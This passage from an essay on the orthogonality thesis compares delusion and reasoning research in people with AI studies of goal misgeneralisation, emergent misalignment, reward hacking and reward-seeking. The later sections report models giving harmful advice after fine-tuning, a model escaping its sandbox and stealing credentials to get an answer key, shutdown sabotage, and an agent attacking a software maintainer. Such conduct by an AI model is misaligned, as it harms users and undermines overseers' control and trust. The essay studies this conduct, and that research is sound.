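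Müller and Cannon could say that "bad" means neither of these, and that killing everyone is bad whatever anybody wants. Häggström admits that his reply would fail if there were objective moral truths that any sufficiently intelligent agent would learn and then have to act on, but he doubts that there are. He also admits some circularity, because he assumes that a machine can have a stable final goal such as making paperclips, which is part of what he is defending.

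Müller and Cannon's best evidence is that people do revise their goals. Häggström suggests that they do so out of confusion rather than intelligence. He thinks people don't know what their final goals are, if they have any, so they try one after another until something suits them. If he is right, cleverer people should be no better than others at getting rid of bad aims. It is easier to test whether they are better at getting rid of false beliefs, because evidence can contradict a belief but not a goal.

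### The husband who sees an impostor

In Capgras delusion, a person believes that an identical-looking impostor has replaced someone close to them, often their spouse. In *Delusional Belief*, Coltheart, Langdon and McKay explain it with a "two-factor" theory, which holds that such a delusion needs two separate faults.

A familiar face normally makes the skin sweat slightly more than a stranger's does. Ellis and colleagues (1997) showed famous and unfamiliar faces to five people with Capgras delusion and found no such difference, although all five could recognise every famous face. Another team found the same with the faces of patients' own relatives. The patients' skin did respond to other things, so the fault seems to lie in the connection between recognising a face and responding to it.

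A man with this fault sees a woman who looks exactly like his wife, but he does not have the usual response to her. This is surprising, so he looks for an explanation. The idea that she is a stranger explains the missing response, because he would not be expected to respond to a stranger that way. Coltheart and colleagues therefore call the inference legitimate, even though its conclusion is bizarre. At this stage the idea is only a hypothesis, and people often entertain odd hypotheses.

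The missing response can't be the whole explanation, because patients with ventromedial damage, the kind EVR had, also respond no more to familiar faces than to unfamiliar ones, yet they don't think their wives are impostors. Coltheart and colleagues conclude that people with Capgras delusion must also have an impaired ability to evaluate beliefs. The man doesn't reject his belief even though it is absurd, his wife protests, and his friends and doctors tell him he is wrong. The researchers suspect that this impairment comes from damage to the outer side of the right frontal lobe.

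They also apply the theory to other delusions. One patient, TH, thought that the man he saw in the mirror was a stranger. He no longer understood how mirrors work. When someone held an object over his shoulder so that he could see only its reflection, he reached into the mirror for it. If he took the mirror for a window, the man he saw through it would have to be somebody else. But other people have lost their understanding of mirrors without becoming deluded, so TH presumably had trouble evaluating beliefs as well. According to the theory, the content of a delusion depends on the first fault, which varies from patient to patient, while the second fault, the trouble evaluating beliefs, is always the same.

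This is awkward for both sides of the debate about the orthogonality thesis. If the theory is correct, a delusion persists because the patient's reflective competence is impaired, and opponents of the thesis suspect the same of anyone with a strange or cruel aim. But the impairment seems narrow, since a patient can be unable to reject one absurd belief and still reject others.

The evidence for such a narrow fault is weaker than the textbook cases suggest. *Cognitive neuropsychiatric analysis of an additional large Capgras delusion case series* (Currell, Werbeloff and colleagues, 2019) describes 34 people with the delusion, identified from the records of a London mental health service. Twenty-five also had other delusions. Seven thought that someone outside the family had been replaced, including one who suspected the whole population of Great Britain. A missing response to familiar faces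 can't explain a delusion about strangers. Only ten people had a recorded score on a short test for cognitive impairment, and six of those scored below the normal range. Only seven brain scans were available, and they didn't point to damage mainly on the right. *Capgras Delusion in Posterior Cortical Atrophy*, a study of one patient over several years, does implicate right frontal areas. It also cites research on stroke patients that connected such delusions to regions involved in familiarity and in noticing that an expectation has failed.

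### How well deluded patients reason

*Derationalizing Delusions* (Bell, Raihani and Wilkinson, 2020) reports that numerous studies found no general difficulty with simple deductions when they compared deluded patients with other people of the same IQ. Early researchers had expected such a difficulty, which would make sense if deluded people have trouble evaluating beliefs. Most patients draw ordinary conclusions about matters unrelated to their delusion.

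Researchers then looked for something subtler, and the best-known candidate is the "jumping to conclusions" bias. The usual test uses two jars, one with 85 red beads and 15 blue ones, the other with the proportions reversed. The experimenter hides the jars and shows the participant beads from one of them, one at a time, until the participant is ready to say which jar it is. Researchers count a decision after one or two beads as jumping to a conclusion. This standard is fairly strict, because if both jars are equally likely at the start and the first two beads are red, the chance that they came from the mostly red jar is 0.85² / (0.85² + 0.15²), or about 97%.

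*Psychosis, Delusions and the "Jumping to Conclusions" Reasoning Bias* (Dudley, Taylor and colleagues, 2015) pooled 55 studies. People with psychosis, the loss of contact with reality in which delusions are common, asked for between 1.4 and 1.7 fewer beads before deciding than other people did. The difference from healthy people was about half a standard deviation. Roughly half of the people with psychosis decided after one or two beads, but so did 29% of healthy people. Among people with psychosis, those who currently had delusions asked for only 0.6 fewer beads than those who didn't. That difference seems too small to explain, on its own, a belief as strange as the belief that one's wife is an impostor.

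Much of the bias may reflect lower general ability. Tripoli, Quattrone and colleagues (2021), in *Jumping to conclusions, general intelligence, and psychosis liability*, tested 817 people in their first episode of psychosis and 1,294 people from the general population. They used a harder version of the beads task, with jars split 60 to 40. The first two beads were different colours, so anyone who decided after two had no evidence either way. After adjusting for age, sex, ethnicity and country, the patients asked for 1.4 fewer beads than the general population group and had IQs almost 17 points lower. Adjusting for IQ as well shrank the gap to 0.3 beads, which was no longer statistically significant, so IQ accounted for 79% of it. Patients with more pronounced delusions were no hastier than other patients.

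The 79% is a statistical estimate from a single round of testing, and psychosis itself may have lowered the patients' IQ scores. Another large study from the same research network, *A replication study of JTC bias, genetic liability for psychosis*, also took general ability into account and still found the bias much more common among patients than among healthy people. But it was almost as common among the patients' siblings, so a person can evidently show the bias without having a psychotic illness.

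Researchers also disagree about whether the bias is linked to delusions in particular. Mclean, Mattiske and Balzan (2017), in *Association of the jumping to conclusions and evidence integration biases with delusions*, concluded that it is, after finding that people with schizophrenia who had no current delusions were no hastier than healthy people. *Jumping to conclusions and delusional ideation* (2025) combined 42 studies of 7,604 people and found no meaningful relationship between hastiness and how strongly people were drawn to delusional ideas, although patients with current delusions were hastier than the general population. Inflexibility about beliefs has a stronger link to the severity of delusions, but *Reasoning and interpretation cognitive biases related to psychotic characteristics* points out that some measures of inflexibility overlap with measures of the symptoms. If a psychologist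 rates people as inflexible because they won't give up their delusions, people with firmer delusions will tend to be rated as more inflexible.

On average, deluded patients reason less well than healthy people, but this explains little about their delusions. Bell and colleagues note that 40 to 50% of deluded patients show no sign of jumping to conclusions, and that most people with severe cognitive difficulties never become deluded. They doubt that researchers should be looking for a general fault in reasoning, because healthy people also adopt equally strange beliefs when the people around them hold them. In one family, a husband, two sons, a sister-in-law and a nephew all adopted a relative's delusion that the neighbours were persecuting them through the ceiling. Members of one small religious group wrapped themselves in white cloth to ward off an electromagnetic attack. They could presumably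 reason about other things as well as anyone else, but they didn't apply that ability to the belief they shared.

Coltheart and colleagues mention that the mathematician John Nash, who won a Nobel prize, expected to become Emperor of Antarctica. Nash did his prize-winning work before he fell ill, so his case doesn't show that he could do such work while deluded.

Deluded people are also poor examples of agents who pursue strange goals effectively. People with Capgras delusion generally don't go looking for the husband or wife they think has been replaced, and Currell and colleagues found no record that any of their 34 patients had attacked the supposed impostor. Delusions offer the orthogonality thesis only limited support, by showing that a person can reason normally about most things and still fail to correct a belief that everyone around him can see is false. A cruel aim should be even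 harder to correct by reasoning, because the person who has it need not be wrong about any fact.

### Clever people and their own side

Few people are deluded, but everyone makes errors in reasoning. The psychologists Keith Stanovich and Richard West spent years studying which of these errors become rarer as intelligence rises, and some clearly do. One is accepting an invalid argument because its conclusion is true, as in "All mammals breathe, whales breathe, therefore whales are mammals." People who do better on intelligence tests are better at noticing that the conclusion doesn't follow. In Stanovich and West's research, students' scores on the American university entrance test correlated at roughly .35 to .5 with their scores on problems like this one, on statistical reasoning and on judging the quality of arguments.

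Other errors hardly vary with intelligence. In *On the relative independence of thinking biases and cognitive ability* (2008), Stanovich and West reported seven studies in which cleverer students were about as prone as others to many well-known biases, such as letting an irrelevant number influence an estimate or sticking with a bad choice because they had already paid for it.

Myside bias is the tendency to judge evidence by whether it favours one's own side. In one experiment, Stanovich and West told American students about a German car that was eight times as likely as a typical family car to kill the people in the other vehicle in a crash. About 78% thought the United States should ban it. When other students read that the car was American and that Germany was considering a ban, only about 51% thought Germany should ban it. Students with high test scores were as biased as the rest. In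 an earlier study, Stanovich and West had asked nearly 1,500 students about subjects such as smoking, drinking and religion, on which the students' own habits gave them a side. Again they found very little sign that more intelligent students were less biased.

They explain the difference between the two sorts of error by what a person has to do to avoid each one. To avoid any bias, a person has to notice that the first answer that comes to mind needs checking, know a better way to reach an answer, and hold back the first answer long enough to work out the second. Intelligence tests mostly measure this last ability, because anyone taking a test already knows there is a problem to solve. The student who reads about the German car has no such warning. When people see both versions of a question, or are told to set their own opinions aside, the more intelligent ones tend to do better, so the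 distinction between ability and motive also appears in healthy people.

Most participants in these studies were university students, whose scores vary less than the general population's, and this makes correlations look smaller. Many studies also measured a bias with a single question, which is an unreliable way to compare individuals. When Stanovich, West and Maggie Toplak built a full-length test of rational thinking in 2016, total scores correlated at about .7 with cognitive ability. Intelligent people are therefore considerably more rational overall, even if they are no fairer to the other side of an argument.

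Dan Kahan and colleagues argued that intelligence can even make this kind of bias worse. They gave about 1,100 Americans a table of figures to interpret. When the figures concerned a skin cream, people who were good with numbers did better. When the same figures concerned gun control, those people were more divided by politics than the others, apparently because they used their skill mainly when the obvious reading went against their side. Persson and colleagues (2021) did not reproduce this finding in a preregistered replication. Ben Tappin and colleagues have also pointed out that scrutinising a surprising result more closely can be reasonable, and isn't necessarily a defence of one's party. The claim that more intelligent people are more biased towards their own side now looks doubtful, though the claim that they are hardly less biased has held up better.

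### Crime and cooperation

None of this measures whether more intelligent people have better aims. We have to judge that by how they treat others, and on average they treat others somewhat better than less intelligent people do.

The best-documented link is with crime. In a large Danish sample, Terrie Moffitt and colleagues (1981) found a correlation of −.19 between IQ and the number of offences a young man had committed, which fell only to −.17 when they held social class constant. In a later study in New Zealand, Moffitt and Phil Silva found that young people who admitted to offences the police didn't know about also had lower IQs than those who had committed none, which suggests that the link isn't simply due to clever offenders avoiding getting caught.

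About half of the link seems to come from family background. Thomas Frisell and colleagues (2012) compared the test scores of about 700,000 Swedish men at age 18 with their convictions for violent crime. The association was −0.19 across the whole population but −0.10 between full brothers, who mostly grow up in the same home. For psychopathy, which is closer to a measure of moral concern, the pooled correlation with intelligence was weaker still.

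Intelligence also correlates with cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma. In this two-player game, each player does better by cheating, whatever the other does, but both do better if neither cheats than if both do. Garett Jones (2008) gathered experiments in which American students played the game repeatedly. Students cooperated 5 to 8% more often for each additional 100 points in their university's average entrance test score.

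Eugenio Proto, Aldo Rustichini and Andis Sofianos (2019) tested this more directly. They sorted people by their scores on a test of visual puzzles and had the higher-scoring and lower-scoring groups play the game separately. Intelligence had a large effect on cooperation, and the effect grew as people gained experience of the game. They also sorted people by agreeableness, a personality trait that includes kindness and trust. More agreeable groups cooperated more at first, but the difference soon faded.

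### Self-control, foresight or concern

At least three things could explain why cleverer people behave better: they may have better self-control, see their own interests more clearly, or care more about others. These explanations have very different implications for the orthogonality thesis, and they make different predictions about whether cleverer people would commit a profitable crime that nobody would ever discover.

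| If intelligence brings | Cleverer people would commit the perfect crime |
|---|---|
| Better self-control | About as often as others, if everyone has time to think it over |
| Better foresight of their own interest | More often |
| Greater concern for others | Less often |

There is good evidence that more intelligent people have more self-control. Noah Shamosh and Jeremy Gray (2008) pooled 24 studies of how people choose between a smaller reward now and a larger one later, and found that more intelligent people tended to have a weaker preference for the immediate reward (r = −.23). A good deal of crime is impulsive, like the petrol station robbery by the man who didn't want to walk home for his wallet. But a person who resists such impulses may have the same aims as one who gives in to them, and self-control is just as useful for carrying out a fraud.

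The results on cooperation fit foresight better. Suppose two players get 3 points each in a round when they both cooperate and 1 each when they both cheat, and a player who cheats a cooperator gets 5. After each round there is some chance that the game continues, and anyone who cheats can expect the other player to cheat from then on. If that chance is 75%, a player who always cooperates can expect 12 points in total and one who cheats from the start can expect 8. If it is 25%, cooperating is worth 4 points and cheating about 5.3. So a completely selfish player who can calculate this will cooperate in the longer game and cheat in the shorter one.

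Proto and colleagues found that intelligence mattered most in games where cheating brings a gain now and a larger loss later. We would expect this if more intelligent people are better at seeing what is in their interest. If they were cooperating out of concern for the other player, we would expect agreeableness to have had a longer-lasting effect.

There is less evidence that intelligent people care more about others. The best tests are anonymous games, played once, in which a player can give money to a stranger and get nothing back. Studies of whether more intelligent people give more in these games have had mixed results. Even a clear positive result would be hard to interpret, because people who score high on intelligence tests often have more money and may miss a few dollars less. Intelligence may sometimes make people kinder, since someone who understands how a decision will affect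 a stranger at least has the chance to care about it. But researchers can explain most of the better conduct of intelligent people without assuming that they have better final goals.

### What an average can show

Suppose, generously, that the whole link comes from concern for others, and that concern and IQ are normally distributed with a correlation of .2. About 1 person in 44 would be at least two standard deviations below average in concern, compared with about 1 in 140 among people with an IQ of 130. In a population of eight billion, roughly a million people would still have an IQ above 130 and that little concern for others.

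The possibility claim needs only one person who is both very clever and callous, so even a much stronger correlation would not refute it. The correlation is relevant to the default claim, at least for people, because in this example very clever people are about a third as likely as average to be callous. If you had to choose which of two strangers to trust and knew only their test scores, it would be sensible to choose the one with the higher score.

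Whether the same applies to a machine depends on which explanation is correct. A machine with more self-control would pursue its existing goal more steadily. Like Miller and colleagues' paperclip machine, a machine with more foresight would cooperate while it needed people and had reason to fear them, but it might stop once that changed. A more intelligent machine would be likely to have better final goals only if intelligence brings concern for others and machines, too, acquire that concern along with their intelligence, as the entanglement hypothesis holds.

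## Capable AI systems with the wrong aims

With a machine, unlike a person, researchers can choose everything it learns, train one copy on good examples and another on bad ones, and compare the two copies' aims and abilities. The results bear on both the possibility claim and the default claim.

### The agent that ran past the coin

CoinRun is a simple video game in which a character starts at the left of a level and has to get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) trained an agent to play it by reinforcement learning, in which a program tries actions and a reward signal strengthens the ones that work. The agent earned 10 points for reaching the coin and none for anything else. The levels varied a great deal, but during training the coin was always at the right-hand end, next to a wall.

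The researchers then put the coin in random places. The agent still dodged enemies and cleared obstacles, but it generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level. It had learned to go right, which had always led to the coin in training. Langosco and colleagues use the term "goal misgeneralisation" for cases where an agent keeps its skills in new circumstances but uses them for something other than what its training rewarded.

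Such an agent still picks up many coins because they are on its path. A later study, *CoinRun* (2023), trained an agent in the same way, and it got the moved coin in 59% of levels. A baseline agent got it in 55.5%, and better dodging could explain the difference.

Langosco and colleagues made the end wall permeable to test whether the agent was heading for the wall or simply going right. The agent reached the wall 114 times and ran straight through every time. Yet the critic, the part of the program that estimates how well things are going, gave its highest values just before the wall. The critic had therefore learned a different substitute for the coin than the part that chose the moves.

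In another game, the agent earned points for opening chests, and each chest used up a key. Keys were scarce in training. When the researchers made keys plentiful, the agent went out of its way to collect all of them before opening the last chests, although it needed only half. Judging by its behaviour, the agent seemed to have learned to pursue keys as a goal in themselves, rather than only as a way to open chests.

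These failures differ from those caused by a misspecified reward, where designers reward the wrong thing. Suppose they reward a system whenever its code passes a set of tests, and it learns to mark the difficult tests "skip". It then scores highly even if the code doesn't work. The CoinRun designers rewarded what they wanted, but the agent's score fell when the coin moved. A better reward would not have helped, but placing the coin at random in 2% of the training levels greatly reduced the problem.

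*Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022) describes a similar failure in an agent that had to visit coloured spheres in the right order. In training, the agent learned to follow an expert. When the researchers replaced the expert with a partner that always took the wrong order, the agent kept following and lost more and more points, even though its inputs included the losses. When they instead turned its view upside down, it got stuck near the top of the map. The stuck agent had lost its competence, much as EVR had, while the agent following the wrong partner still navigated the obstacles skilfully.

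Unlike EVR, the CoinRun agent never had the right aim. It learned its skill and its wrong aim together, so the skill did not depend on first learning the right aim. But the agent could play only one game and could not reflect on anything, so someone who expects intelligence to bring good sense has no reason to expect good sense from it.

### Fine-tuning on bad code and bad advice

Large language models have much broader abilities. Developers first train them to predict an enormous amount of text, and then to behave as helpful assistants. Anyone with access can later fine-tune a model, which means training it a little more on a small set of examples.

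In 2025, Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 programming requests, each paired with code that contained security flaws. The users in these examples hadn't asked for the flaws, and the assistant never mentioned them. Afterwards, the model gave harmful answers to questions unrelated to programming. It praised Nazis, gave dangerous medical advice and suggested violence as a way to make quick money. The researchers called this emergent misalignment, and *Nature* published a version of the study in January 2026.

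*Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026) describes two control models. One learned from the same requests with secure code. The other learned from the same insecure code, but in its examples the user wanted insecure code for a legitimate purpose, such as teaching a security class. Neither became broadly misaligned in the original tests, so learning to write flawed code was not enough to cause the change. It seems to have mattered that the assistant was slipping flaws into the work of someone who trusted it.

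Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) at OpenAI got the same effect without any code. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, they wrote correct and incorrect answers to questions about health, law, car maintenance and five other subjects, and trained models on each kind. Only the models trained on incorrect answers began to misbehave. When asked how to make money fast, a GPT-4o model trained on bad car maintenance advice recommended robbing a bank, running a Ponzi scheme and counterfeiting. A version of GPT-4o that had never had safety training changed in much the same way, so the fine-tuning did more than weaken a habit of refusing.

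Wang and colleagues also used reinforcement learning on o3-mini, a model that writes out its reasoning before it answers. They gave it no examples of bad advice, but scored its answers higher when they were wrong. This training made the model broadly misaligned too.

Even these models answer most questions acceptably. *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?* (2026) asked three fine-tuned models 168 questions, eight times each. The model trained on bad medical advice gave misaligned answers 27% of the time, the one trained on bad financial advice 35%, and the one trained on bad sports advice 27%.

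Such figures depend heavily on the grader, which is usually another language model. Gupta, Nutter and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, scored the same set of answers several ways and got rates from 3.7% to 12.9%, depending on which model did the grading and how they treated borderline scores. They also fine-tuned a small model only on unpopular tastes in art and music, and 5.9% of its coherent answers were misaligned. A rate of a few per cent may therefore show only that the training data were unusual.

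### How much ability the models keep

A fine-tuned model's harmful answers would be weak evidence about its aims if fine-tuning had made it worse at everything. According to Gupta and colleagues, the original study found little loss on certain standard tests of ability. But the misaligned models did worse on TruthfulQA, which tests whether a model gives true answers where people often believe false ones. They scored 47.4%. A wrong answer on that test is hard to interpret because the model may have lost the knowledge or become more inclined to say false things.

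Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026) made a much larger comparison in *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*. They fine-tuned eight freely available models on each of 13 harmful datasets. They then tested for eight kinds of misbehaviour, including deception, discrimination and hostility to humans, using only questions on subjects the fine-tuning didn't cover. For 12 of the datasets, they also trained a control model on the same prompts with good answers, and the controls hardly changed.

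The researchers measured each change in a model's rate of misbehaviour as a fraction of the largest possible increase. If *r* is the rate before fine-tuning and *r′* the rate after, the shift is (*r′* − *r*) / (1 − *r*). A model that misbehaved in 20% of its answers before fine-tuning and 44% after would have a shift of 0.24 / 0.8, or 0.3. They measured ability with science questions, school mathematics problems and tests of following instructions.

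| Model | Average shift in misbehaviour | Change in ability (percentage points) | Change in share of coherent answers (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ministral-3-14B | 0.565 | −6.7 | −23.0 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 0.306 | −1.7 | −11.1 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.236 | +1.0 | −26.5 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 0.220 | +1.3 | −14.2 |
| Gemma-3-4B | 0.217 | −5.9 | −16.7 |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.197 | +0.6 | −12.9 |
| Gemma-4-31B | 0.079 | +0.3 | −0.9 |
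| Qwen3.8-27B | 0.001 | +0.2 | −0.1 |

Ministral changed most, but it also lost the most ability, so some of its apparent misbehaviour may be plain error. Llama is a better example. It became considerably worse behaved and lost less than two points of ability. Four other models misbehaved more and scored slightly higher than before. (The last model in the table barely changed at all, possibly because its unusual design left much of it out of the fine-tuning's reach.)

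The last column fits the orthogonality thesis less well. Most of the models that changed a lot also gave more confused or rambling answers. Domingues and colleagues excluded those answers when they counted misbehaviour, so the harmful answers they counted were coherent. But a model that rambles more often has lost some competence, and the ability tests could easily miss this because, like an IQ test, they consist of short problems with the goal already given.

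Gemma-4-31B comes closest to a clean dissociation. Its ability held up and its answers stayed coherent, yet its shift for deception alone was 0.425. That figure needs some caution because all the models already gave deceptive answers to about half or more of those questions before fine-tuning. These results suggest that a model can acquire a bad goal and lose very little ability, but they don't establish Yudkowsky's strong form of the thesis.

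### Why a narrow lesson spreads

To investigate why these models praised Nazis without being trained to, Wang and colleagues compared GPT-4o's internal activity before and after fine-tuning. They used a sparse autoencoder to break that activity down into about two million features, then picked out ten that most strongly controlled misalignment. They called the strongest a "toxic persona" feature. Turning it up made the ordinary model give harmful answers, and turning it down in a misaligned model made such answers less common. Some of the misaligned reasoning models also mentioned a "bad boy persona" in their reasoning.

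In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) traced similar features in four other models to the kinds of text that activate them, and found recurring stories about villains and domination among a million web pages. On this account, a model has learned from human writing what sort of character gives bad advice on purpose, and fine-tuning on bad advice makes it play that character everywhere.

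Nadaf (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace*, blocked such a pattern of activity while fine-tuning one medium-sized model. The share of misaligned answers fell from 27.7% to zero. But the model also failed to learn the narrow bad behaviour, so this experiment did not separate the narrow lesson from the broad one.

Models can be trained to behave badly on one subject and normally on others, but this takes some effort. *Narrow Misalignment is Hard, Emergent Misalignment is Easy* describes models that give bad medical advice but are otherwise normal. To produce them, the researchers had to penalize any change in the models' behavior on other subjects. *Emergent Misalignment is Easy, Narrow Misalignment is Hard* reports that learning to behave badly in general is a more stable and efficient solution for a model than learning to behave badly on one subject.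 Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, tried several learning schedules and found none that taught the narrow task equally well with less harm elsewhere.

Other researchers doubt that the models take on a new character at all. In *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) used the original model's internal activity to measure how close each test question was to the fine-tuning data. Closer questions drew more harmful answers, with an average correlation of −0.73 between distance and harmfulness. A model merely instructed to act evil shows no such pattern. When Li and colleagues rewrote bad advice as code, or insecure code as advice, without changing the content, the rate of misalignment fell by about half on average. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) found that models which seemed to recover almost at once after a few good examples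 were largely responding to the length of those examples.

Dubiński and colleagues showed that fine-tuning can misalign a model in some contexts but not others. They fine-tuned GPT-4o on a mixture of 90% insecure code and 10% ordinary helpful conversation. Fewer than one in 200 of its answers to standard questions were misaligned, but a quarter were misaligned when they told the model to write its answer as Python code. They trained another model on recipes that contained poison only if they also contained fish. None of its answers were misaligned when a user complained of being bored on a road trip, but 9% were when the user was bored on a fishing trip.

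Both sides of the orthogonality debate can use these findings. A supporter can point out that training on a few thousand examples gave a capable model worse aims but left most of its ability intact. Wang and colleagues then reversed the change, at least on their tests, with about 200 good examples. The supporter can argue that both changes should have been harder if good aims were part of what makes a model capable.

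An opponent can reply that the model's values changed together. Bostrom's graph illustrates the idea of replacing one final goal with another while leaving everything else unchanged, and that turned out to be hard. Perhaps good values also change together, so that teaching a model to be honest about code also makes it somewhat more honest about medicine.

The opponent is probably right about this, but the point links values only to other values, not to intelligence. Under the entanglement hypothesis, responsiveness to ethics is tied to general intelligence, so removing one damages the other. Domingues and colleagues tested eight models, and in six of them ability changed by less than two points, even though some of those six behaved much worse. The best evidence for the hypothesis is the loss of coherence, but larger changes in behaviour did not consistently come with larger losses of coherence,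 and Domingues and colleagues treat the loss as a side effect of fine-tuning.

### When bad behaviour amounts to a goal

Most of the evidence on emergent misalignment concerns what models say in answer to a single question, such as a recommendation to rob a bank. That answer could come from a goal, from playing a part or from a habit. As an example of how easily researchers can be misled, Gupta and colleagues cite some models that sabotaged a mechanism for shutting them down, which looked like self-preservation. A later investigation found that much of this behaviour came from unclear instructions and an incentive to finish the task.

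One solution is to define goals by behaviour alone. Under Shah and colleagues' definition, a system's behaviour is consistent with a goal if the system performs the corresponding task well, even if it neither represents the goal internally nor desires it. This fits Bostrom's view, which allows for minds in which nothing corresponds to a desire. But the definition is too permissive, because several goals can fit the same behaviour, as "get the coin" and "go right" did before the coin was moved.

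Langosco and colleagues proposed a stricter test. It compares how probable a system's path would be if the system were pursuing some goal with how probable the path would be under an arbitrary rule. In a small grid maze, the test gave a probability above 99.9% that a system heading for the goal's old location was pursuing a goal, and about 7% for a system that had got stuck. The test requires a list of all the goals the system might have. That list is easy to make for a maze, where each goal is a square, but nobody has one for a language model.

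Systems that cheat in training offer better evidence, because they act over many steps. Developers reward models for completing tasks, but the reward is often imperfect and models learn to exploit it, which is called reward hacking. In November 2025 Monte MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic reported that a model that learned to reward hack in the company's real training environments became misaligned more broadly. As Dubiński and colleagues recount, telling the model during training that such cheating was allowed substantially reduced this broader misalignment, much as giving a legitimate reason for the insecure code had done. Wang and colleagues at OpenAI had found a milder effect, in which models that cheated on real coding tasks became more deceptive and more inclined to sabotage oversight but did not become broadly misaligned.

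In a 2026 follow-up from Anthropic, *Training a misaligned reward seeker*, Qi, Wright and colleagues trained a large model on 80 environments that they knew it could cheat in. In simulated security tests, the model broke out of its restricted environment, stole credentials and attacked other organisations' computers to get an answer key. In one case, it did so after describing the target as real. Before this training, the model never made an unauthorised attack. In its written reasoning, the trained model expressed a strong wish to satisfy the grader. It seemed well behaved in tests with no obvious grader, and the researchers found no sign that it cared about rewards beyond the current task or about its own survival.

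This is much closer to what the thesis describes than a chatbot's nasty remarks are. The model carried out long, difficult plans, and a single aim explains both when it did harm and when it didn't. However, the tests were simulations, and the aim lasted only as long as the task. Anthropic (2026) also recounts an incident outside the laboratory. An autonomous AI agent submitted a contribution to a widely used piece of free software, and when a maintainer rejected it, the agent published a personal attack on him to make him change his mind.

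Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) devised a direct test for this aim in *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*. They trained two copies of a model on different sets of invented articles and textbooks. In the first copy's set, the automatic grader rewards a compact way of writing a loop in Python, while OpenAI's leaders prefer the longer way. In the second copy's set, the two preferences are reversed. If the first copy then writes compact loops 90% of the time and the second 20%, the "grader gap" is 70 points, and the model is following the grader's preference over its developers'.

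They applied the test to successive versions of OpenAI's o3 from a capability-focused training run that included no safety training. The grader gap tended to grow during training, while the gaps between other authorities, such as users and developers, stayed small. Whether later versions were honest also depended largely on whether they believed the grader rewarded honesty or dishonesty. The average gap was 86 points in a model that other researchers had trained to cheat and 33 in the unmodified version.

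The experiment changes what a model believes about the grader and tests whether its behavior changes accordingly, which is much better evidence of an aim than the model's descriptions of itself. As Højmark and colleagues acknowledge, it can't show whether the aim is final. A model might try to please the grader as an end in itself, or to protect some other goal from further training.

### Consistent and inconsistent error

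These experiments set out to produce bad aims. Ordinary failures might look quite different. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, asked whether models go wrong by steadily pursuing the wrong thing or by behaving inconsistently, like the frontal patients with their disorganised judgment. They gave models the same problem at least 30 times and divided the error into two parts:

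error = bias² + variance

Bias is the consistent part of a model's error, and variance is the part that changes from one attempt to the next. Their measure of "incoherence" is variance divided by total error. If the right answer to a question is A, a model that always answers B has an incoherence of 0. Under a version of the measure based on squared error, a model that answers A 60% of the time and B 40% has a bias² of 0.32 and a variance of 0.48, so its incoherence is 0.6.

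Hägele and colleagues tested Anthropic's Sonnet 4, OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini, and the Qwen3 family on difficult science questions, software repairs and questions about safety. The longer a model reasoned or the more actions it took, the larger the share of its error that came from inconsistency. Attempts at the same question were also less consistent with one another when the reasoning was longer, so the pattern was not only due to hard problems taking longer.

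Larger Qwen3 models made fewer errors overall. Their remaining errors were more consistent than those of smaller models on easy questions, but equally inconsistent or slightly more so on the hardest. In an artificial task, Hägele and colleagues trained models to imitate a procedure that moves step by step towards a target. As the models grew, their bias shrank faster than their variance, which suggests that they learned the right target faster than they learned to keep heading for it. Hägele and colleagues therefore expect failures of advanced AI on complex tasks to resemble industrial accidents more than the pursuit of a wrong goal.

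That is a serious challenge to the idea of a superintelligence that turns the planet into paperclips in pursuit of a bad goal. If it is right, a capable system can have a bad goal, but this is not what usually goes wrong. However, measured consistency is an imperfect guide to goals. A model that gives the same wrong answer about chemistry every time scores as perfectly consistent, even though it has no goal of being wrong about chemistry. A burglar who tries a different window each night has the same aim throughout, even though his methods vary.

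Inconsistency can also be partly reduced by averaging several attempts, which divides the variance by the number of attempts and leaves the bias unchanged. If the model that answers A 60% of the time averaged its answers in batches of ten, its variance would fall to 0.048 and its incoherence to about 0.13. Hägele and colleagues point out that an agent acting in the world often can't do this because it can't undo its actions, but they expect other ways of correcting errors to help.

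Hägele and colleagues used only tasks with known right answers, and they believe the models' training rewarded roughly the right things. They worry that where the reward is faulty, consistent error will come to dominate as models improve. The model that Qi, Wright and colleagues trained on 80 faulty rewards fits that worry. It is also newer than the models Hägele and colleagues tested, and it kept to one aim through long sequences of actions.

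### Whether more capable models behave better

More capable AI models often do better on safety tests, but their scores may not show that they have better aims. *Safetywashing* (2024) compared dozens of models and found that many safety benchmarks correlate highly with general capability. It suggests that these benchmarks may measure little else. For example, a model that knows more will repeat fewer popular myths, whatever its aims. Similarly, more intelligent offenders did better when researchers asked them to pick out the moral rules from a list.

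More recent evidence doesn't show that models' aims steadily improve with ability. Domingues and colleagues found no clear relationship between a model's size and how easily fine-tuning corrupted it. Their two newest models changed least, but the pattern did not hold across the rest. In the o3 training run, the model increasingly tended to side with the grader during the reinforcement learning meant to make it more capable. That run left out safety training, so it is reasonable evidence of what capability training does by itself, though only for one model and one method.

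Højmark and colleagues summarise related signs from Anthropic's system cards, the reports it publishes on each new model. A monitor inside Claude Opus 4.8 detected awareness of a grader in about 5% of the training episodes sampled. Claude Fable 5 increasingly kept track of whether it could exploit its environment for reward, and this sometimes affected what it did. A model must be aware of a grader to try to please it, but awareness alone doesn't show that it wants to.

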